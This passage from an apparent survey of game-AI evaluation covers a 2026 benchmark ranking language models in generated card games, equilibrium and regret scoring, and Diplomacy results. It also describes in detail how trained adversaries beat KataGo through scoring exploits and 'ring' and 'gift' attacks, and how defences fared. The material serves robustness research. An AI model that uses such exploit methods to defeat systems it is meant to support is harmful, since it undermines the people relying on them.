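- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal turns out.
- *Opponent dependence* is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
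- *Information* is how much a simple search program loses if it ignores its own cards when planning.
- *Precision* is how much it costs to choose an action next to the best one, such as a slightly larger bet.

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. At each decision, they simulated every action $a$ in many contexts $c$, where a context fixes the unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later choices. They then split the variance of the payoffs into three parts:

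$$V_{\text{total}} = V_a + V_c + V_{a \times c}.$$

$V_a$ comes from actions that are better on average, and $V_c$ from contexts that are favorable whatever the player does. $V_{a \times c}$ is the remainder, which comes from actions that are good in some contexts and bad in others. Temporal contingency is the average of $V_{a \times c}/V_{\text{total}}$ over the decisions in a game. Despite its name, it doesn't isolate planning. As Shadarevian and colleagues point out, guessing a hidden coin flip scores the maximum of 1, though it takes only one move and no foresight.

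Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September against fewer opponents. Every match was a single deal, which the same two models then replayed with seats swapped, and they remembered nothing from earlier deals. The 40,412 matches gave each model $i$ a strength $\alpha_i$ in chips per game, through the equation

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the chips that model $i$ gained minus those that $j$ gained, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The strengths sum to zero, so this is a comparative score.

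In the table, "easiest" and "hardest" each refer to a third of the 50 games. The last two columns give ranks among the ten models that also played six new games. LMArena is a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

| Model | All 50 games | Easiest third | Hardest third | Rank in six new games | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | −0.03 | +1.29 | 1 | 5 |
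| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.21 | +1.05 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.25 | +1.04 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.29 | +0.96 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.23 | +0.60 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +0.86 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | +0.16 | −0.12 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 6 | 9 |
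| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.08 | −0.90 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −1.01 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −1.32 | −3.68 | 10 | 10 |

The top four models are too close to rank. Hard games separate the models much more than easy ones, partly because the difficulty measure weights its five axes by how strongly they affected the models' results. But the pattern is nearly the same when games are sorted by temporal contingency alone, which doesn't depend on the results. The gap between the best and worst model grows from 1.8 chips in the lowest third of games to 5.0 in the highest, though some of this growth reflects larger stakes.

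The ranking also depends on counting chips. Shadarevian and colleagues refitted the ratings using only who won each deal, and the new order had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the old one. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

With generated games, unlike chess, there is also a risk that the written rules don't match the program that runs the game. An audit found omissions or errors in 34 of the 50 rulebooks, and later checks found a bug in one part of the program. When Shadarevian and colleagues corrected these and reran four of the games most likely to be affected, no model's rank changed by more than one place.

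### Against the exact equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 26 of the games exactly and one more to within a negligible error. Ten models played against the equilibrium strategy in all 27 games, from both seats, so that a perfect player would break even on average. The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.32. Unlike the tournament ratings, these scores are absolute, because perfect play is known to average zero.

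The matches were too few to tell the frontier models apart. The ten models played 1,080 matches, four per model per game, and the interval for the frontier group is wider than the gap between first and sixth place in the tournament. Regret, the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best one, is a finer measure. Shadarevian and colleagues computed it for 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games, assuming that both sides played the rest of the deal at equilibrium. The frontier models chose an action with zero regret 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest. The three weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time in each third.

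But the figures for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games. Nearly all the others were too large to solve on one machine, and sampling alone found millions of distinct states in one of them. The two games that could be scored may well be easier than the rest. Most of the games where models differ most therefore have no known solution, and the only evidence for those games is how models do against each other.

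The match results allow a rough check on whether performance in easy games predicts performance in hard ones. Across the twelve models, strength in the easiest third of games has a rank correlation of about 0.70 with strength in the hardest third. The easy games were enough to identify the bottom four models, which are the same and in the same order in both rankings, but not to order the top eight. GPT-6 Astra, for example, moves from eighth in the easy games to first in the hard ones. Much of the reshuffling is probably noise, since only 0.32 chips separate the top eight in the easy games.

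As rock-paper-scissors showed, a player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be exploitable. A player can also have zero regret against that opponent and be exploitable. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker always folds the queen when facing a bet. Against equilibrium play, calling and folding with the queen are worth the same, so each fold has zero regret. But a first player who noticed the habit could bluff with every jack and gain 1/6 of a chip per hand over the equilibrium result.

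Shadarevian and colleagues tested for part of this weakness by giving each model the same prompt ten times in situations where equilibrium play requires choosing at random between actions. The strongest models nearly always repeated the more common action, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. The researchers calculated that if a model played perfectly everywhere else, a best-responding opponent could exploit these habits to win about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 from the top tier on average and 0.13 from the weakest models.

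These losses are small, but they do not measure the models' exploitability, because the calculation replaces all their other choices with equilibrium play. Those choices can also have weaknesses, such as taking a zero-regret action too often. The test is also less informative for several Google models, because their calls used a fixed random seed and the ten answers were bound to repeat.

### Why the top-ranked model did badly in an easy game

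GPT-6 Astra ranks first overall but has a strength of −0.95 in the game with seed 4968. The deck has three cards, and the rules publicly reveal who holds the queen, so that player knows the opponent has the jack or the king. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability 9/13. Nine in 22 bets are then bluffs, so calling and folding with the queen have the same expected value.

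Both GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra included this solution in their reasoning but used it differently. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was the right choice in this tournament because the players who bet almost always held the king. GPT-6 Astra bluffed with the jack against Llama, which called with the queen every time, and lost six chips on each bluff. DeepSeek also called every time, on the assumption that a bet was equally likely to come from either card.

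GPT-6 Astra still won chips in this game, by an average margin of +0.90. Its rating is negative because the rating adjusts for the strength of the opponents, and other models did better against Llama. Llama's strength in the game is −1.85, so if it was the only opponent GPT-6 Astra met there, the equation gives −1.85 + 0.90 = −0.95.

An exact regret score would not count the bluffs as mistakes, because the equilibrium strategy mixes bluffing and checking with the jack, so both must be worth the same against an equilibrium opponent. The tournament score counts them as large errors. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, and an evaluator who moves from a solved game to an unsolved one usually has to switch from exact regret to a tournament score.

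Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how well models respond to an opponent whose strategy they know. Three language models wrote complete strategies as computer programs, and other models played against these programs, sometimes with the program's full strategy in the prompt. In five solved games, the researchers could score play from 0 for the worst possible response to a program to 1 for the best. With the strategy in view, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 (values above 1 reflect luck). Without it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Llama scored 0.53 either way. Strong models could thus work out a nearly perfect response to a known strategy but had trouble guessing a hidden one, and a single deal gives them little chance to learn it.

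### Games outside the benchmark

The most open-ended evidence comes from games that Shadarevian and colleagues added after building the benchmark. For ten new games from the same generator, they predicted each model's strength from the original 50 games and fixed the predictions before any match was played. The rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.96 for these games and 0.83 for ten generated card games without betting, where players draft cards or play them for their effects.

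They then built six games outside the betting-game generator and fixed the analysis before play. Ten models took part.

| New game | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (cards, secret objectives) | 0.88 |
| Market Salad (card drafting) | 0.66 |
| Declare Race (cards, timing and bluffing) | 0.84 |
| Board game with hidden areas | 0.79 |
| Market with repeated product competition | 0.78 |
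| Contract negotiation over four issues | 0.82 |
| All six combined | 0.95 |

The market and the negotiation are not zero-sum, so equilibrium play in them would not guarantee any player a fixed value. If the ranking carries over to these games, it holds even without such a value to measure play against.

The ten models consist of five frontier models and five clearly weaker ones. If a new game ranked all the frontier models above the weaker ones but ordered each group at random, its rank correlation with the benchmark would still average 0.76. Most of the single-game correlations are close to that, and Market Salad's is below it. They show that the difference between strong and weak models carries over, but not much more.

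The order among the five frontier models carries over less reliably. The rank correlation for their strengths in individual games ranges from 0.70 in Hidden Agenda to 0.10 in the market and −0.40 in the board game, where Claude Fable 5.1 came first. For all six games combined, the correlation is 0.70 among the frontier models and 0.90 among the weaker ones. With five models, a random order reaches 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, so the benchmark is of limited help in choosing between two frontier models.

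Perhaps the ranking just reflects general ability. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues computed a *partial* correlation, which estimates how closely two rankings agree once the part that a third ranking explains has been removed. Let $r_{xy}$ be the correlation between the benchmark and the new games, and let $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ be the correlations of each with LMArena. Then

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.72 \times 0.72}{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 0.90.$$

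The benchmark therefore predicts something about the new games that LMArena does not. LMArena also ranks all five frontier models above the others, so the gap between the two groups can't fully explain this. Much of the benchmark's added predictive value comes from two models. LMArena ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first of the ten and GPT-6 Astra fifth, while the benchmark and the new games both rank GPT-6 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.1 fifth. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00, so the benchmark's independent contribution could be modest.

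In the negotiation, the benchmark ranking correlated at 0.82 with how much each model earned for itself, but only at 0.54 with how much value the two sides created together. Shadarevian and colleagues rated models in both the market and the negotiation by the difference between the two players' payoffs. This scoring treats the negotiation as a contest, which makes it resemble the card games more than a negotiation in which both sides mainly want a good deal.

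All six games run on the same engine, with two players and similar prompts. Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative games, games with more players and play over several deals to future work. Their results support applying a coarse ranking across a fairly wide range of short two-player games, but provide no evidence about a simulated town or seven-player Diplomacy, where reputations form and players take sides.

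### Checking a judge of reasoning against chips

When no best play is known, evaluators often ask another language model to judge a player's reasoning. These judgments also need to be checked against a criterion, which here was the players' results in chips. Gemini 3 Flash scored the reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 on three scales: use of private information, planning ahead and thinking about the opponent. It saw the rules, the prompt, the player's response and the move, but rated only the reasoning.

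Shadarevian and colleagues asked whether each kind of reasoning was associated with more chips in the games that should reward it. Each extra point for reasoning about private information was associated with 1.15 more chips in the third of games where information mattered most than in other games (standard error 0.38). For planning, the difference was 0.93 chips per point in the games highest in temporal contingency (standard error 0.34). Reasoning about the opponent showed no such pattern. Four judges from three model families scored the same 869 pieces of reasoning, and the overall result was the same with each judge's scores.

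This is a better test than agreement between judges, because judges may share the same biases, but it is still fairly weak evidence that the judge measures good reasoning. A model may discuss its hand at length when that hand is decisive, and the final chip margin includes a lot of luck. The result also depends on the complexity measures used, since neither association was statistically significant with an earlier set. Using exact regret as the criterion, where available, would have removed the luck of the deal.

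### Other solved games, and what counts as a correct answer

Results for small language models are much less encouraging. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on two-player zero-sum games written as payoff tables. The model handled famous textbook games perfectly, but it failed most of the time on unnamed games with random payoffs, even when each player had only two options.

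The model had to write down a complete strategy for both players, with a probability for every option. For a payoff table $A$ and strategies $p$ and $q$, Nie and colleagues measured

$$E(A, p, q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j,$$

which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. They divided this by twice the range of the payoffs and counted a result below 0.10 as a success. The model got four attempts per game. The table gives the percentage of games in which the best attempt succeeded, with the percentage for the first attempt in brackets where available for the trained models.

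| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Rule: always take the option with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on a solver's answers | 100 (100) | 97 (84) | 61 (33) | 32 (12) |
| Trained with exploitability as the reward | 85 (77) | 66 (50) | 37 (21) | 18 (7) |

Both kinds of training used only 2×2 and 3×3 games. Some of the skill carried over to larger games, but at a lower level. The model trained on a solver's answers went from perfect scores in 2×2 games to 61% in 5×5 games and about 1% in 12×12 games. The same kind of model succeeded 95% of the time when Nie and colleagues hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 table by adding options that no sensible player would choose, so long tables alone don't explain the failure. After training with exploitability as the reward, success in 5×5 games varied widely, at 58%,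 40% and 14% in three separate runs.

These results don't contradict the strong play in GENSTRAT, because they come from far smaller models and a different task. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Always showing heads has zero regret against an equilibrium opponent, so it would not count as a mistake under a GENSTRAT-style score. In the test by Nie and colleagues, a model that recommends heads for both players has a scaled exploitability of 0.5 and fails. Nobody has given GENSTRAT's frontier models this harder test across whole games.

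An evaluator could instead compare a model's answer with the equilibrium that a solver returns, but that score is less stable. Suppose that, whatever the opponent does, one option yields 0, another yields 0.01, and a third yields -1. Only the 0.01 option is equilibrium play. If the first option's payoff rises from 0 to 0.02, the correct answer switches completely to that option, although choosing the old one gives up only 0.01. Nie and colleagues prove that exploitability can't jump like this. If no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, each of the two terms in $E$ changes by at most $\delta$, so $E$ changes by at most $2\delta$.

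Their own example is matching pennies with ever smaller stakes $\epsilon$. While the stakes are above zero, the only equilibrium is to choose each side half the time. At zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a common type of solver returns a fixed choice such as heads. The exploitability of always choosing heads shrinks smoothly with the stakes, as $2\epsilon$. But the guarantee applies only to exploitability in payoff units. The success rate divides by the payoff range, so always choosing heads scores 0.5 at any stakes above zero.

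Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, acknowledge that measuring distance from one equilibrium has a similar problem, because it penalises other actions that are worth just as much. They tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. One of their measures was regret, which they compared with the regret of a player who chose at random. Across 180 combinations of model, memory setting, game and opponent, the models did clearly better than random in 100 and clearly worse in 39. Sometimes a model repeated the same action whatever its cards, so a good score could be a coincidence. This became much rarer when the researchers slightly raised the randomness setting used to generate answers.

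Games without hidden cards allow an even simpler score, the share of moves that are optimal. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) used it for tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played both games almost perfectly. In 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, each model drew between 91 and 100. But each lost all ten of its Connect Four games against a moderately strong search program, making about ten moves per game on average.

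Memorisation could explain good play at tic-tac-toe, since the game is so familiar. Rada and Lisý disguised it as a game in which players claim numbers from 1 to 9 and win with three that add up to 15. They then added 5 to every number to make the game harder to recognise. Among the smaller models they tested, GPT-OSS fell from 90% optimal moves to 78%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 99.5%. Recognising the game therefore can't explain all of the good play.

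Connect Four has been solved, and the first player can force a win. Plomecka and colleagues list it and checkers as the two fully solved games among the ten on Game Arena, but their leaderboard rates models in both games only by their results against other models.

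## Go programs that beat every human and lose to weak opponents

Nobody has solved Go on the 19×19 board, which has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Evaluators rate Go programs by their games against each other, and the best programs rate far above any human player. If a very high rating implied nearly perfect play anywhere, it should in Go, a two-player zero-sum game with no luck or hidden information. Researchers tested this by training an opponent to beat one specific program.

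In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both do. The player with the larger area wins.

The program tested was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions explored per move.

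### An opponent trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the trained opponent, or *adversary*, plays by the normal rules. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not use its weights. KataGo was not trained further, so it could not adapt to the adversary.

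The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. A normal Go search uses the player's own network to predict the opponent's moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. The adversary could therefore find moves that worked against KataGo even if a decent human player would have refuted them. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

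The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area containing stray enemy stones doesn't count as territory, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's areas and got it to pass too early, winning 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

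They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary, which won in a different way. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points either way, but more search clearly didn't remove the weakness.

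The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponents', and a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs.

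Human players carried the attack over much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, so it doesn't depend on access to the program's network.

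### Why the ratings missed it

The adversary beats KataGo, amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs. A single rating per player can't represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

The Bradley-Terry model, on which Elo ratings rest, shows how wrong the prediction can be. Suppose KataGo beats an amateur in 99 of 100 games, and the amateur beats the adversary in 9 of 10. With $K$, $H$ and $A$ for KataGo, the human amateur and the adversary, the model multiplies the odds:

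$$\frac{\pi_K}{\pi_A} = \frac{\pi_K}{\pi_H} \times \frac{\pi_H}{\pi_A} = 99 \times 9 = 891.$$

KataGo should then lose to the adversary about once in 892 games, but in the test at 4,096 visits it lost 973 of 1,000. Ratings based on those games alone would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above KataGo, and so above every human professional.

Fitting the ratings to all the results doesn't solve the problem. If each of the three players beat the next in the cycle in 97 of 100 games, each would have 100 wins and 100 losses. The best-fitting ratings would then be equal and would predict an even match for every pair, although one player in each pair would win 97% of the games.

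The adversary also wasn't in the pool when KataGo earned its rating, and adding it would have changed little. A program that wins every game against 99 ordinary opponents and 3% of its games against the adversary still wins 99% overall. Rating methods that use several numbers per player can represent a cycle, but only after someone has found the adversary and added it to the pool.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that in games like Go, results fit a single ranking more closely as players improve, which gave some reason to expect that cycles would be rare at this level. Their adversary falls outside that pattern because it isn't a skilled player.

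### Learned best responses, from small games to Go

The attack on KataGo closely resembles the method that Timbers and colleagues had checked against exact answers in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Both fix one player's strategy, so finding the best response becomes a problem with only one decision-maker, which standard reinforcement learning can tackle. In poker, Timbers and colleagues' search also has to estimate which cards the opponent is likely to hold, as Local Best Response does. The KataGo attack doesn't need this step because Go has no hidden information.

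The learned method is a poor substitute for an exact calculation where one is possible. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation did in 30 microseconds. But it can also be used in games where an exact calculation isn't feasible.

Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, to play Go. It won every test game against two older programs. Their exploiter learned to beat it at every search setting they tried, although more search made the exploit slower to find. As with the first KataGo adversary, the exploit depended on computer scoring. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full and then won, although AlphaZero had predicted its own victory with certainty. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and given AlphaZero the game. Wang and colleagues report that in a later version of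 this work, the exploiter won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

These win rates give lower bounds on exploitability, for the same reason that Local Best Response does in poker. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is zero. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games then averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1, which makes it nearly as exploitable as a player who always resigns.

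Maximum exploitability is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a Go program always plays the same move in the same position, and draws are impossible. If any sequence of moves beats it from a position it should have won, a best response can play that sequence every time. Its exploitability is therefore either 0 or 1, and almost certainly 1 for any program that doesn't play perfectly. Timbers and colleagues similarly call exact exploitability uninformative for such players, and suggest measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit.

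KataGo was thus bound to have some losing line, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But a modest amount of computation was enough to produce a weak player that beat it with a simple plan people could copy. Beating KataGo might instead have required playing even better Go than it does, or finding one obscure sequence of moves. Nobody could have told from KataGo's rating that it would make a mistake amateurs can avoid.

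The scoring method therefore carries over from small games to Go, but in Go the informative result is how much effort it takes to find an exploit. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that effort, and a failed attack doesn't rule out finding an exploit with less.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) suggests how much effort an evaluator might need to make before a failure to beat an agent is convincing evidence that the agent is robust. Its evaluation, which didn't involve Go, used 2,328 attackers against each agent. The strongest attack settings against one defence were mostly not the strongest against another, so an evaluator who reuses a known attack can easily overrate a new defence.

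### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as before, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

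Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two more defences. The first was nine rounds of training. In each round, an adversary learned to beat the current version of KataGo, and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The second was a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that it might misjudge large rings because its network was convolutional, meaning that it processes small neighbourhoods of the board and gradually combines the results. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players.

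New adversaries beat all of these programs at some search settings:

| Defended program | Attack | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
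| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. The attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The win rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because a different adversary played each network. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits and the attack on the May 2024 network won 56%, but the later network may not be weaker. The nine-round experiment had a similar problem. Some of the intermediate versions of KataGo seemed hard to beat, but the final adversary beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

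The defences partly worked. The version trained for nine rounds nearly always beat the adversaries it had already faced, and the separately trained adversary had little success against deeper search (4% in the table). Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, but nobody has shown how large it would have to be.

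The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against a copy of itself may never learn to handle positions that the copy also misjudges.

In 2026 KataGo moved to a transformer design. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks yet, but the earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume they are safe. In August 2026 the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat top programs by playing deliberately senseless moves, even after giving the programs nine stones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is weak evidence about any particular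 network, but it shows that a leading professional considers the problem unsolved.

### When the worst case matters less

One could reply that hardly anyone plays like the adversary. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Timbers and colleagues' example of the strong chess player with one hidden weakness also supports this.

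A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo still is against normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each game with two extra stones, lost the first game and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin chose an opening that simplified the board, then protected the lead. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win, whereas Pelrine had beaten an older KataGo after giving it nine stones.

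The reply holds when a score is meant to predict results against the kind of opponents who produced it, provided that they don't start looking for weaknesses. If opponents arrived at random, and one in a thousand knew the ring attack and always won with it, KataGo would lose only 0.1% more of its games. But if a program plays for money on a public server, people who know the attack have a reason to seek out the program, and others can quickly learn the attack from them. The rating then predicts future results poorly. Whoever the opponents are, the rating is also not evidence that the program plays almost perfectly.

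KataGo's rating does give some support for using it as an answer key for ordinary positions. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) does this to test Go agents built on language models, using positions from the first 150 moves of human games. KataGo evaluates each candidate move separately with 1,000 visits. The paper selects positions first by differences in predicted score, because the estimated chance of winning barely changes once one side is far ahead. The large rings that KataGo misjudges are presumably rare in such games, and a test of clearly good and bad moves doesn't require perfect evaluations. If a position does contain such a ring, KataGo's answers would need an independent check, even where it is 99% confident.

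## No-press Diplomacy with two players and with seven

A perfect Go strategy would be safe against every opponent, including one that knows the ring attack. But in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between seven players, an equilibrium strategy can lose badly when the other six players follow a different equilibrium. Diplomacy also has a popular two-player version with the same map and the same kinds of orders. Researchers at Facebook used one training method on both versions, which comes close to a controlled experiment on how extra players affect an evaluation.

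### Orders and scores

The map shows Europe divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain *supply centres*. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each. Capturing centres lets a player build more units, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. In *no-press* Diplomacy the players can't send messages, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. There are no dice. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so support decides most fights.

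*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, so neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseilles supports the French move, France wins by two units to one. Germany can prevent this only with Italy's help. If Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont on the same turn, the attack cuts the support, and the two armies block each other again.

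Many games end in an agreed draw. Most of the evaluations below then use *sum-of-squares* scoring, which gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Under *draw-size* scoring, another common rule, each would get a third. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or 14.3%.

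### Two players: better than the best people, and easy to exploit

The two-player version, France vs. Austria, is a zero-sum game. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play it without human games. On each turn, one neural network proposes promising sets of orders for both sides, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, and the networks learn from it. An idealised form of this procedure, which considers every legal set of orders, provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but there is no such proof for games with more players.

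Finding good candidates is hard, because a player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible sets of orders. In one position from a game against a person, Austria had over four million possible sets, and only two of them dislodged a French army. People quickly spotted these two, but an early version of the program missed them. DORA therefore also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time in its best candidates.

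Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 official games against DORA after as many practice games as they wanted. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, which resembles AIVAT's correction for a player's own random choices in poker. DORA was still clearly stronger after the correction, and none of the five had a winning record against it.

Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained an exploiter against it, starting from DORA's own networks. The exploiter won 90.5% of games, whereas a copy of DORA would have won half. It won 85.8% against a version of DORA that also searched for new candidate orders during play. A simpler exploiter that treated DORA as a black box won only 77.0%, so an evaluator who used only this one would have found a much smaller weakness.

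As in Go, results above the human level came with a large weakness that experts had not found. Exploiting a frozen opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium, because the opponent can't learn to take advantage of the exploiter's habits. The value of the two-player game still gives these results a clear meaning, since equilibrium play would have kept the exploiter from winning more than half the time.

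### Seven players: the majority wins

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues again trained DORA without human games. They compared it with DipNet, a program that imitates human moves, and SearchBot, which combines such imitation with search. They also trained a *human-started* agent with DorA's learning method. This agent began from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its training candidates from human-like play. In each test, one copy of a program played against six copies of another. The table gives the lone program's average score.

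| Lone program | Against six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored 11.0% against SearchBots, which averaged 14.8% each. A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% against DORAs, which averaged 16.5% each. The program in the majority did better both times, so which one ranks higher depends on which program fills the other seats.

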